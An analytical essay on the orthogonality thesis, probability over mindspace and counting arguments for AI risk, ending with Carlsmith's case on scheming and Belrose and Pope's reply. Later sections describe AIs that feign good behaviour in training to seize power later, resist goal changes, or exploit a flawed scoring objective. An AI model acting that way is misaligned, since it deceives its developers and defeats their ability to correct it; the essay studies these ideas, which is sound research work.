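Each agent on Bostrom's graph has a final goal, so some possible minds can't be plotted on it. Yampolskiy thinks someone could create a system with no final goals, which would not be very motivated to accomplish anything. He also describes minds whose goals change at random and minds with many goals of different priority. Humans may have drifting goals. Bostrom remarks that people often seem happy to let their final values change, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are.

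Other minds could have goals that someone else sets, and there are at least two ways to build such a mind. In one design, the machine's only final goal is to do whatever its operator currently wants, so the operator can change its task without changing that goal. In the other, the operator overwrites the final goal itself. If that machine plans well and cares about its present goal, it has the same reason to resist the change as Gandhi has to refuse the pill.

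The orthogonality thesis is compatible with all of these minds, and also with designs whose apparent goals, as Yudkowsky notes, may shift as they become more intelligent. The thesis doesn't imply that a future AI is certain to have a fixed goal, though people sometimes read it that way. The reasoning that allows for a stable paperclip maximizer also allows for unstable and goalless minds.

Omohundro argued that efficient goal-directed systems tend to protect their goals, so a critic may object that minds whose goals drift would not keep drifting. His argument applies to a system that is already trying to achieve something and can foresee that a change would get in the way. A machine that only predicts the weather when asked might be extremely good at prediction and have no goal to protect.

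### The trillion-bit argument

The size of the space is also the basis of an argument for the orthogonality thesis. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky considers only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. There are 2^1,000,000,000,000 different strings of exactly that length, a number with about 301 billion digits, and almost as many shorter ones. He then compares two kinds of claim:

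- "Every mind has property P" has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, because a single exception refutes it.
- "Some mind has property P" has as many chances to be true, because a single example confirms it.

He concludes that people should resist making claims about all minds, including negative ones such as "No mind wants only paperclips." He thinks people make such claims mainly because they imagine themselves in the mind's place. They think of reasons they would never devote themselves to paperclips, then suppose that a machine would find the same reasons and reject its own code.

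The exact size of the space isn't important. Yudkowsky's entry on the orthogonality thesis uses a million bits, and a companion Arbital entry, *Mind design space is wide*, uses a billion yes-or-no design choices. These sizes count descriptions, and the number of minds may differ because many strings won't encode a mind and several may encode the same one. With numbers this large, that difference hardly affects the argument.

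A more serious problem is that "chances" here means cases, not probabilities. The claim that some even number greater than 2 is prime has infinitely many chances to be true in Yudkowsky's sense, one for each such number, but it is false because every one of them is divisible by 2. A single reason can rule out every case, however many there are. Someone who believes that moral truths motivate every sufficiently intelligent mind claims to have such a reason. The size of the space justifies looking hard for exceptions, but it can't show that the reason is wrong.

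Yudkowsky raises a similar difficulty himself. "Some highly intelligent mind believes that 2 + 2 = 5" has as many chances to be true as "some highly intelligent mind wants only paperclips", so if the number of possible minds were enough to establish the second claim, it would also establish the first. A sceptic can reply that minds with the false belief, like minds that want only paperclips, might all be weak, defective, unusually complicated to specify or unlikely to occur in the real world. Yudkowsky accepts that, for anyone who doesn't already believe the thesis, the size of the space supports "at best" its ultraweak form, in which the minds that want paperclips may all be feeble.

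He finds the same weakness in one version of the argument from Hume. Some process inside a mind makes it rank curing cancer above making paperclips, and a different process in another mind could reverse the ranking. This is true, but a different process could also make a mind give a different answer to 2 + 2.

Anyone defending more than the ultraweak form of the thesis needs to explain why an agent's goals are easier to vary than its arithmetic. Yudkowsky argues that a false belief about arithmetic would spoil an agent's predictions, while a strange goal would not. He also points out that the builder of an expected-utility maximizer can choose its utility function, but he knows of no simple and effective design that lets the builder choose what the agent thinks 2 + 2 equals.

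The size of the space may still be useful to designers. Arbital suggests that people can ask what most minds would be like, and that if most seem to have a property they dislike, they may be able to find a special design that lacks it. For example, if most capable machines would resist being switched off, there might be an unusual one that wouldn't. Designers would need some insight into how such a machine could work, since nobody could check two to the trillionth power designs one at a time.

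## Why a set of possibilities has no probabilities of its own

Some people argue that a future AI is unlikely to be friendly because friendly minds are rare in mindspace. In one LessWrong discussion, a participant called respect for the preferences of existing agents "a very narrow target in mind-space". Another commenter replied that the mindspace of the orthogonality thesis is only "a set of possibilities". The argument from rarity also needs what the commenter called the "random potshot" version, which assumes that developers are as likely to hit any one mind as any other, and so will probably hit an alien one. Equal chances are only one way to assign probabilities to the set, and the commenter thought them unrealistic because developers are deliberately trying to copy human minds and can't build just anything.

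How much developers' aims change the odds depends on how they build AI. However they build it, a set of possibilities has no probabilities of its own, and the example of a die is enough to show this.

### The same goals with different odds

Probability theorists call the set of everything that could happen the sample space. For one throw of a die, it contains the numbers from 1 to 6. A probability distribution assigns probabilities to parts of that set. In the standard theory, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, it has to meet three conditions:

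- No probability is negative.
- The whole set has probability 1.
- If two parts of the set have no outcome in common, the probability of landing in one or the other is the sum of their probabilities.

A fair die meets these conditions by giving each face a probability of 1/6. A loaded die that shows a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time also meets them. The two dice have the same sample space, so someone who knows only the possible faces can't tell the dice apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the axioms fix only two values, 1 for the whole set and 0 for the empty one. All other probabilities have to come from outside the theory. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel writes in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that "we can't get numerical probabilities out of nothing."

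Mindspace is at most a sample space, which is a set of possible outcomes without probabilities attached. Suppose an AI could have any one of 1,000 goal systems, 10 of which are friendly to humans. The table gives four ways of assigning probabilities to the 1,000 systems.

| How the probabilities arise | Calculation | Probability of a friendly goal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone draws a goal with equal chances for all 1,000 | 10 ÷ 1,000 | 1% |
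| A developer hits a friendly goal 90% of the time and otherwise draws with equal chances | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 | 90.1% |
| The building process always ends at the same unfriendly goal | 0 | 0% |
| Someone sorts the goals into friendly and unfriendly and treats the two kinds as equally likely | 1 ÷ 2 | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but all four assignments obey Kolmogorov's conditions and use the same list of goals. Studying the list more closely would not help anyone choose between the assignments. To choose, a person would have to find out how the AI gets its goal or, in the last case, defend a way of reasoning without knowing that.

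The example also shows when the size of mindspace matters. Suppose philosophers discover another million possible goals, all unfriendly. The chance that an equal draw is friendly falls from 1% to about 0.001%. The developer's chance falls only from 90.1% to just over 90%, because the extra goals matter only in the one case in ten when she draws blindly. Even Yudkowsky's two to the trillionth power mind designs would not lower her chance below 90%. Anyone who makes a counting argument, inferring that an outcome is likely because more of the possibilities have it, therefore needs a reason to think that the real process resembles the equal draw.

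### Why equal weights are not neutral

An equal draw may seem the fair assumption for someone who knows nothing about the process. This assumption rests on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities you have no reason to rank. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle, though he criticized it. It works well in some cases. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you have no clue which, a probability of 1/3 for each door seems right, and any other way of dividing up the possibilities would be odd.

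The 1,000 goals can be divided up in several ways, and each gives a different probability that a goal is friendly. Treating every goal as equally likely gives 1%. Treating "friendly" and "unfriendly" as equally likely gives 50%, and so weights each friendly goal 99 times as heavily as each unfriendly one. Sorting the goals into friendly, indifferent and hostile gives 33%. Someone could claim ignorance as the reason for any of the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the same objection from Terrence Fine, who wrote in 1973 that anyone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, yet the principle of indifference gives different probabilities for each.

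A goal can nearly always be divided further, which weakens a defender's argument that single goals are the natural units because they are the most finely divided. "Make paperclips" covers making steel paperclips, plastic paperclips, and both in any proportion, and "look after people" can be split just as finely. Splitting the unfriendly goals while leaving the friendly ones whole makes friendliness look rarer without changing anything about AI.

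In physics, experiments have had to settle a question of this kind because the list of possible states could not. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states, and we want the probability that both are in the same state. If exchanging the particles counts as a new arrangement, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state in two of them, so indifference gives 1/2. If exchanging them makes no difference, there are only three arrangements, and the answer is 2/3. If they also can never share a state, there is only one arrangement, and the answer is 0. Photons follow the second way of counting and electrons the third. No known particle follows the first, although it may well seem the most natural.

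Critics object that the principle extracts information from ignorance. Its supporters reply that equal weights are the honest way to handle ignorance, since unequal weights would imply some knowledge. The critics answer that a person who knows nothing should give a range of probabilities, perhaps the whole range from 0 to 1, or none at all. For the 1,000 goals, the critics' answer seems more candid, since a person who says "1%" can't give any reason to prefer that figure to 33% or 50%.

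### Infinitely many minds

An equal draw is at least possible among 1,000 goals. Yampolskiy's proofs imply that the set of minds is countably infinite, meaning that there are infinitely many minds and they could in principle be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. No distribution gives every member of such a set the same probability. If every mind had a probability of one in a million, any million and one of them would together have a probability above 1, and the same problem arises with any other positive probability, however small. If every mind had probability 0, the total would be 0 instead of 1.

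The last step assumes that probabilities add up over an infinite list as they do over a finite one, a rule known as countable additivity. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought nobody had properly justified this rule. Without it, every mind could have probability 0 while the whole set still had probability 1. Shackel thinks that giving it up might leave us with an unacceptably impoverished theory of probability. Giving it up also wouldn't settle the odds of friendliness. Suppose there are infinitely many friendly minds and infinitely many unfriendly ones, and someone lists each mind exactly once. If she alternates the two kinds, about half of any long stretch of the list is friendly. If she instead puts 99 unfriendly minds after each friendly one, the list still includes every mind, but the friendly share is about 1%.

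Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits avoids the problem by making the set finite, so equal probabilities are possible again. But about half of all the bit strings within any such limit have the maximum length, and about a quarter are one bit shorter. A string drawn with equal chances will almost certainly be close to the maximum length, so giving every string the same probability is a strong assumption about which minds are likely.

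Another option is to weight programs by length, as AIXI does, so that the weights can add up to 1 even over an infinite set. Suppose each of the 1,000 goals corresponds to one program, and the programs for the 10 friendly goals are ten bits longer than the others. Each friendly goal then has 1/1,024 the weight of an unfriendly one, and the probability of friendliness is about 0.001%. If the friendly programs are instead ten bits shorter, the probability is about 91%.

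The lengths also depend on the programming language. In a language with a single command for human welfare and none for paperclips, the friendly programs might well be shorter. If developers or training methods favour simple goals, that could be a good reason to weight programs by length, but this claim about developers and training methods needs its own evidence.

### Bertrand's chord

Uncountably infinite sets, such as all the points on a line, cause a different difficulty. They do allow uniform distributions, but too many of them. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed this in 1888 with a puzzle about a circle. Draw an equilateral triangle inside the circle so that its corners touch the edge. Now randomly draw a chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is it to be longer than one of the triangle's sides? Three reasonable methods give three answers:

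1. Start the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose its direction with equal chances for equal angles. The triangle's sides divide the possible directions into three angles of 60 degrees. As Norton explains in *Bertrand's Geometrical Paradoxes*, only chords in the middle angle are longer than the side, so the probability is 1/3.
2. Choose a radius and place the chord at right angles to it, with equal chances for equal lengths of the radius. The chord is longer than the side if it crosses the inner half, so the probability is 1/2.
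3. Choose the chord's midpoint with equal chances for equal areas of the circle. The chord is longer than the side if its midpoint lies in a smaller circle with half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats some set of possibilities evenly. The methods give different answers because an even spread over angles is not an even spread over distances or areas. MIT's *Bertrand's Paradox*, a page of teaching material, concludes that the solution to such problems often depends on how one interprets the word "random". Shackel suspects that any number between 0 and 1 could be the answer under some way of measuring the chords.

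The same thing can happen with a numerical scale. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 describes how much an AI cares about people, and a machine counts as friendly if its number is above 0.5. If equal stretches of the scale are equally likely, a machine has a 50% chance of being friendly. The square of the number also runs from 0 to 1 and ranks the machines in the same order, but the cut-off on that scale is 0.25. If equal stretches of this second scale are equally likely, the chance is 75%. The machines are the same in both cases, and neither scale is more natural than the other.

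Philosophers still disagree about what Bertrand's puzzle proves. Marinoff (1994), in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, argued that the original question is vague and that the paradox disappears once the question is stated precisely. For example, a question about birds flying over a round flower bed and one about gas particles bouncing off the wall of a round container could well have different answers without contradiction. The physicist Edwin Jaynes instead thought that whatever the puzzle leaves unspecified shouldn't affect the answer, and that this requirement could pick out one distribution. Shackel rejects both solutions. He argues that Jaynes replaced the general question with a narrower one, and concludes that the paradox still refutes the principle of indifference as a general rule.

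For mindspace, the choice between these views matters less than it might seem. If Marinoff is right, the question "How likely is a random mind to be friendly?" is incomplete until whoever asks it says how the mind is picked. If Shackel is right, the principle of indifference can't be relied on to answer it. Jaynes's approach is more promising, but it would need an account of which changes to a description of mindspace make no difference to the probabilities. A circle looks the same when rotated, but nobody has shown that mindspace has a comparable symmetry, least of all one that treats friendly and unfriendly goals alike.

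### Possible outcomes with no probability

A possible outcome can have probability zero, so we can't assume that every possible mind has at least a small chance of existing, or that these chances add up to a serious risk. If someone picks the direction of a chord at random from a range of angles, with no angle favoured, each exact direction has probability zero because there are infinitely many of them, yet one of them is picked. Only ranges of directions, such as 60 to 120 degrees, have a positive probability.

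Some philosophers insist that whatever can happen must have a positive probability. For a case like the chord, they need infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Even if these philosophers are right, such probabilities are too small to worry about.

In the example with 1,000 goals, probabilities of 0 arise for a simpler reason. If a process always ends at the same unfriendly goal, the other 999 goals, including all ten friendly ones, have a probability of 0. They are still possible in the sense that matters to Bostrom, because each is free of contradiction and some other process might produce it. Proving the logical version of the thesis would therefore not show that any paperclip maximizer has a chance of being built.

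### Two meanings of "random"

People often describe the goals of future AIs as random, which makes it easy to confuse different claims. Another LessWrong discussion began with a thought experiment about a magically powerful AI that writes a constitution for the Earth. The AI generates every possible text of 10,000 English words, discards any that are nonsense or not constitutions, and picks one of the rest at random. The commenter who proposed this expected people to feel pessimistic just before the AI announced the result, and took that as a sign that most possible outcomes are bad.

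Someone replied that "randomly" here meant "with equal chances", and that the real disagreement was about how the selection works. The proposer conceded the point but said that real AI projects have randomness too. Developers have no mathematical definition of "friendly", so they will use some rough substitute, and nobody knows which. Bugs and the choice of training texts could also affect the result.

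These are good reasons to call the outcome undetermined, meaning that nobody can say in advance what it will be. But as another participant in the discussion pointed out, they don't make all outcomes equally likely. When a champion football team plays a village side, the result is undetermined until the match ends, but nobody gives the two teams equal odds. The outcomes would have to be equally likely for us to infer that what is true of most of them will probably happen.

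The proposer had a good example of the difference. Companies build calculators with different chips and code, which a customer may know nothing about, but every calculator answers 4 to 2 + 2 because the makers know what they are doing and notice when they get it wrong. He thought that nobody yet knows how to make a friendly AI and that developers won't get the same feedback. If he was right, we should expect AI developers to fail more often than calculator makers, but we can't tell from this how much more often.

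### Independence and correlation

The orthogonality thesis is also easy to confuse with a claim about how intelligence and goals go together. In statistics, two things are independent if learning one tells you nothing about the probabilities of the other. For a high level of intelligence and a good goal, this means:

P(high and good) = P(high) × P(good)

Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no tendency either way. Goals have no natural order, so measuring their correlation with intelligence requires some way of scoring them. The simplest way allows only two levels of intelligence, high (1) and low (0), and two kinds of goal, good (1) and bad (0). The table shows four distributions over the same four combinations.

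| | Smarter agents mostly good | Smarter agents mostly bad | Independent, half good | Independent, nearly all good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low intelligence, bad goal | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Low intelligence, good goal | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| High intelligence, bad goal | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| High intelligence, good goal | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| Correlation | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0 | 0 |
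| Chance that a highly intelligent agent has a good goal | 98% | 2% | 50% | 99% |

In the first column, half of all agents are highly intelligent and half have good goals. If the two were independent, the proportion of agents with both would be 0.25, but it is 0.49. Dividing the difference, 0.24, by the largest value it could have, 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.96. Learning that an agent is highly intelligent should therefore raise the probability that its goal is good from 50% to 98%. Yet every combination is still possible, including a highly intelligent agent with a bad goal, so this distribution is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, and the one in the second column is equally so.

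The last column shows why it would be the opposite mistake to conclude from independence that friendly AI is unlikely. Intelligence and goals are independent there, so an agent's intelligence is no evidence about its goal, but 99% of agents are good because nearly all goals are good at both levels of intelligence. The conclusion that friendly AI is unlikely also requires good goals to be rare among the agents in question, and judging whether they are again requires choosing a distribution.

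Defenders of the thesis have encouraged the confusion by calling intelligence and goals independent. Bostrom writes of "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis". *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes a formulation that calls the two "independent variables" and then explains that any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. In the abstract of his paper, as given in *Arguing Orthogonality, published form*, Armstrong also calls them "independent of each other" and then promises to show that agents with nearly any goal can exist. Both the explanation and the promised argument are about possibility. "Independent" presumably means that one can vary without the other, as a radio's volume and station can be set separately. The two could still be correlated in practice, as they would be if most people turned the volume up for the same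 station.

Critics have read the thesis in the stronger sense. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes it as assuming "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values. The paper's evolutionary objection is a fair point against independence. If intelligence and values developed together in every animal, an animal's intelligence is probably some evidence about its values. But the first two columns show just such a strong connection, and every combination is still possible in them.

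### Three readings of the thesis

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, which Sasha Cooper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2022, accuses supporters of the thesis of moving between claims of different strength. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many of its members work on or donate to AI safety.) The post calls this a motte-and-bailey argument, after the medieval castle with a strong tower and a pleasant but exposed courtyard. A person argues for an ambitious claim, retreats to a modest one under attack, and returns to the ambitious one afterwards. Cooper distinguishes three claims:

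- Nearly any motivation could in theory go with high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly.
- There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly, so caution is wise.
- Intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so it is extremely unlikely that AI will be friendly.

Only the possibility claim is the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it. Cooper finds the claim about a substantial chance plausible but holds that it needs evidence about the world, on which arguments for possibility have "virtually no bearing". The claim about extreme unlikelihood repeats the random potshot argument, since it relies on independence and on the enormous number of motivations compared with the few that humans could live with.

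To find out how many people confuse these claims, Cooper ran two small polls. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. Someone then pointed out that "no relationship" could mean that neither logically implies the other, which is close to the thesis itself. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 people chose options about theoretical possibility, but an early commenter had called the claim of no statistical relationship clearly false, which may have put people off choosing it. Cooper guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis believe the independence version. The polls had too few respondents and too different results to give much support to even this wide range, though they do suggest that the wording of the question matters a great deal.

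Quotations are better evidence that the confusion exists. Cooper cites a comment by Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. Unless there is a specific reason to expect a sample from a tiny section of an enormous space, Miles asked, "why should we believe we will hit the target?" His question relies on the principle of indifference. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a friendly AI, and it treats ignorance of the process as if it were knowledge that the process samples evenly. The size of the space is not a good reason for pessimism, though Miles may have separate reasons that are.

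Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented on the post that the possibility claim is the real thesis. He thought Cooper overstated how often experts infer from it that making AI friendly is hard. In his view, that conclusion needs additional arguments, such as instrumental convergence. Cooper answered that the worry was mainly about non-experts, who decide where to donate and what careers to recommend. Some readers' comments supported this. One wrote that, until reading the post, they had believed the thesis was the main reason researchers were concerned about AI. Another had never thought about the difference between "no known law" and "almost no correlation", and blamed the word "orthogonality" for suggesting the stronger claim.

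Byrnes also said he accepted something like the claim of no statistical relationship, provided it was about the space of all possible intelligent algorithms. Cooper couldn't see what a statistical relationship would mean there without actual instances. Age and death, for example, are statistically related however many possible old people one can imagine. Byrnes suggested taking all 2^8,000,000 possible programs of one megabyte, keeping those that count as intelligent, and asking what the members of that set are like. This makes sense because it gives both a set and, by counting every program once, a distribution. But Byrnes said that programmers don't pick programs evenly from that set. He thought it much less likely that an AI they made would have a goal chosen in this way, and he is pessimistic about AI for other reasons.

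A writer on LessWrong answered the same complaint about the word "orthogonality" by saying that the thesis "was always about what agents were possible, not which were likely". He added that it would be very extreme to claim there is no correlation at all between intelligence and goals. That would mean, for instance, that superintelligences were as likely as humans to have goals about phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed was released by burning things. A superintelligence would presumably know that phlogiston doesn't exist. It could still want to collect some, but such goals would probably become rarer as agents learned more chemistry.

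Cooper gives a similar example from childhood, of wanting to be both a palaeontologist and an astronaut before realising that the two careers needed such different skills that nobody could do both. If intelligence regularly exposes such conflicts, more intelligent agents might have fewer conflicting goals. Intelligence and goals would then be correlated, though not necessarily in ways that favour humans. Cooper takes no position on how strong these correlations are.

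Human evidence doesn't settle the question either, because all the general intelligence anyone has observed has a single origin, evolution on Earth. Cooper points out that this can count in either direction. Minds with another origin might be quite different, which would weaken any link between intelligence and human-like motives. Or perhaps only evolution, or a close imitation of it, can produce such intelligence, which would make the link strong.

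### What one counterexample can do

The thesis is still useful against claims about all possible minds. One possible superintelligence with a bad goal refutes the claim that every possible superintelligence must be good, even if such a mind is rare or has probability zero. It doesn't refute the prediction that every superintelligence people actually build will be good, because only a bad one that someone has built would refute that.

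*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) states the thesis as a claim about which minds can exist, and gives separate arguments that the goals produced by training could be dangerous. It warns that the fact that something can be built is no reason to expect that anyone will build it. One commenter on Cooper's post repeated the researcher Ben Garfinkel's comparison to cars, which could in principle be given any goals, though this has almost no bearing on the goals they will have.

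Giving up belief in a guarantee can nevertheless change someone's estimate a great deal. Suppose a person is 80% sure that high intelligence guarantees good goals, and thinks that without the guarantee a superintelligence would have a 30% chance of being good. Her overall probability is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 86%. If the arguments for orthogonality convince her that there is no guarantee, it drops to 30%. A second person is equally sure of the guarantee but thinks that without it the chance would be 95%, because he trusts the developers. His probability drops only from 99% to 95%. Both now accept the thesis, but they disagree about the odds because they have different expectations of the people and methods that will produce the machine.

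## Arguments that count possible goals

Even if intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, the question of how likely they are remains. Many writers on AI risk answer it with a counting argument. They argue that friendly goals are a tiny share of all possible goals, so an AI will probably not have one. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs will deceive the people who train them, describes this as the worry that making a friendly AI requires "hitting a narrow target".

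As the example of the 1,000 goals showed, the argument also needs the premise that an AI is about as likely to get any one possible goal as any other. A formula that holds for any finite list of goals shows how much depends on that premise:

odds against friendliness = (number of unfriendly goals ÷ number of friendly goals) × (average probability of one unfriendly goal ÷ average probability of one friendly goal)

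Counting gives the ratio of friendly goals to unfriendly ones, but the odds of friendliness also depend on how likely each goal is to arise. Suppose there are a million unfriendly goals for every friendly one, but developers' methods make each friendly goal ten million times as likely as the average unfriendly one. The odds are then ten to one in favour of friendliness. An argument based on counting alone assumes that each friendly goal is about as likely as the average unfriendly one.

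Carlsmith illustrates the mistake with an example he first heard from Ben Garfinkel. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, but it doesn't follow that cars are hard to build. A commenter on LessWrong gave a biological version in May 2026. He supposed that most DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce blobs of brain without legs. Real animals that intelligent often have legs, because evolution favours legs. He added that nobody knows how hard it is to create a process that similarly favours not killing people.

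The thought experiment about a randomly chosen constitution makes the narrow-target argument feel convincing because most meaningful texts of 10,000 words would probably be bad to live under. But if the AI instead picked each text with the probability that a human assembly would write it, it would probably pick one much like existing constitutions, even though the set of texts would be the same. The proposer conceded that the method of selection matters but still doubted that training on human texts and feedback would produce human-like values. That doubt is about training, and it would be equally reasonable if mindspace were small.

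### Carlsmith's argument about scheming

A more careful argument counts only the models that training would reward. Carlsmith uses it to discuss scheming, in which an AI performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. For example, an AI that wanted to make paperclips might behave well for as long as its developers could still retrain it. He estimates a probability of scheming of about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands that it is in training, and has been trained by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

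Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, a method that repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its score. Suppose they reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the period over which training scores its behaviour. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that would score highly:

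- A model that wants gold coins during the episode, as its developers intended.
- A model that wants something else that always goes with coins in training, such as gold objects in general, if every gold object there happens to be a coin.
- A model that wants the reward itself.
- A schemer, which wants something beyond the episode and collects coins so that it can pursue it later.

Among models that score well in training, all but the schemer need fairly specific goals. A schemer's long-term goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness, since any of these might give it a reason to behave well for now. There seem to be more possible schemers than other high-scoring models, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. It partly answers the objection about car parts because it counts only models that score well.

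He doesn't endorse it, because it assumes that training is about equally likely to produce each high-scoring model. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The chance that he had Chinese food is 91% if each restaurant is equally likely, but 33% if each cuisine is. Neither figure is much use if Bob loves Mexican food. Training might similarly favour one kind of model over another, regardless of how many models of each kind there are.

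Training might produce a non-schemer even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals. Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) schemer-like goals to each non-schemer goal. If each step of training can at least halve the set of goals that remain, 100 steps are enough to overcome this ratio, and he understands that training a very large model might take more than a million. The steps would help only if non-schemers had some advantage that training could select for. They might have one, since a schemer has to spend effort working out when to cooperate and when to defect.

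Carlsmith instead takes seriously a looser argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score highly, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them, scheming deserves substantial weight. He gives little weight to the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since that explanation requires one odd goal, while many goals lead to scheming. He admits that the argument is "unprincipled and informal", and worries that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because he has heard so much discussion of it.

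Carlsmith also uses the number of schemer-like goals in an argument about the route training takes. If a model has a goal that scores fairly well and then comes to understand that it is in training, further training might push it to the nearest goal that scores perfectly. That goal may be schemer-like because so many of the perfect-scoring goals are, just as the restaurant nearest Bob's house is probably Chinese if there are 100 Chinese and ten Mexican restaurants within ten miles. The argument assumes that the goals are evenly scattered. If all the Chinese restaurants are in one distant neighbourhood, the nearest restaurant could easily be Mexican. Earlier training has also moved the model towards what its developers reward. A small correction could change a goal of getting round gold objects into one of getting gold coins, but to become a schemer the model would have to start caring about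 the distant future and also see good behaviour as a means to its ends.

### The comparison with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both the strict and the hazy argument. They begin with a parallel argument about overfitting, which is when a network learns its training examples but fails on new ones. According to this argument, training should produce a network that overfits, because more functions overfit than succeed on new examples. Success requires a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. In practice, however, networks usually learn patterns that carry over to new examples.

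They count the possible functions for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers (counting from 0000 to 9999) and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions that assign a sum to every pair. The network trained on 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of these functions get all 992 right. A function picked uniformly at random from that group would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting each new problem right, but the real network did far better. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit the training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data, but ordinary training rarely produces such networks.

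Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They reject it altogether because its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A defender might instead follow the philosopher Michael Huemer and apply the principle only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining an outcome. If a model had a goal stored in one place, and the rest of the model computed how to achieve it, the goal would explain the model's behaviour. It might then be legitimate to count possible goals, even though it is not legitimate to count possible behaviours.

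They also argue that networks are unlikely to have such goals. They cite Millidge's argument that keeping goals separate from intelligence takes a lot of computation, and they think a network learns many habits that apply in particular situations. People may then say it has a goal because this is a convenient summary of its behaviour. Carlsmith similarly suspects that humans are somewhere between a clean separation of goals from abilities and a tangle of impulses and rules of thumb, and that fairly advanced AIs will be too.

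Even an explicit objective inside a system may not be the system's goal. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system that asks a language model for many possible plans and picks the one that a second program scores as least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it searched through more plans, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as constantly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's administrators. This example illustrates how an objective can fail to produce scheming, even though patients would still be harmed. It is less informative about a system that can invent its own plans and understands its situation.

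Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but in a pond where small black dots are usually flies, natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at dots. They answer that there is no precise fact about what the frog aims at, and that it only has to behave well in the situations it is likely to meet. This answer works for frogs that stay in the pond, but an honest model and a schemer may behave identically in training and very differently when a real chance to seize power arises. This difference in behaviour would remain even if goals were only a way of describing what a system does.

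They conclude from this that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objections don't support so low a figure, because if counting gives no information about scheming, it doesn't show that scheming is rare either. They would need evidence that training disfavours schemers, and they briefly sketch some. For example, they say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape.

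### Replies to the comparison

Carlsmith replied that it might have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had trained a network. Suppose that Bob also went out for some other entertainment, in a town with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. Counting the venues would have wrongly favored a cinema, but someone who knows only this about Bob should still think it quite likely that he had Chinese food.

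On this view, the success of trained networks is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against schemers. Carlsmith asked what that might be. If training favours models that behave consistently on old and new examples, a schemer may meet that standard, because it pursues the same goal on both. If training favours simplicity, schemers could even have an advantage, because they can have very simple goals. These questions are fair, but the golf example makes the evidence look weaker than it is. Overfitting and scheming are more closely related than choices about golf and dinner, because both concern what a network does outside its training examples.

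He also challenged his critics to explain cases where counting seems right. If one of a town's 1,000 people is a murderer, 1 in 1,000 is a sensible starting probability for each person, although nobody designed the town to work like a fair die. One answer is that goals, unlike people, can be split or merged at will, so there is no agreed way to count them.

A commenter on the essay thought the comparison unfair because researchers had already worked out how to avoid overfitting. Early attempts at training presumably often failed, so worrying about overfitting would have been reasonable then, and we may be at that early stage with scheming now. This seems partly right, since past success at preventing one fault doesn't show that another will be absent from the start. But the reply also abandons the assumption of an equal draw among possible goals, because it treats the outcome as depending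 on methods that people can improve. The commenter also mentioned Yudkowsky's view that we may get only one chance with scheming, which would matter far more than the number of possible goals.

### Counting programs and parameters

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made a more technical objection, that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. He agreed that counting functions is invalid, but training adjusts parameters, and many settings of the parameters can compute the same function. For example, when fitting a straight line to some points, only one line may fit, but a huge number of programs can draw it, because a short program leaves plenty of room for comments and other irrelevant material.

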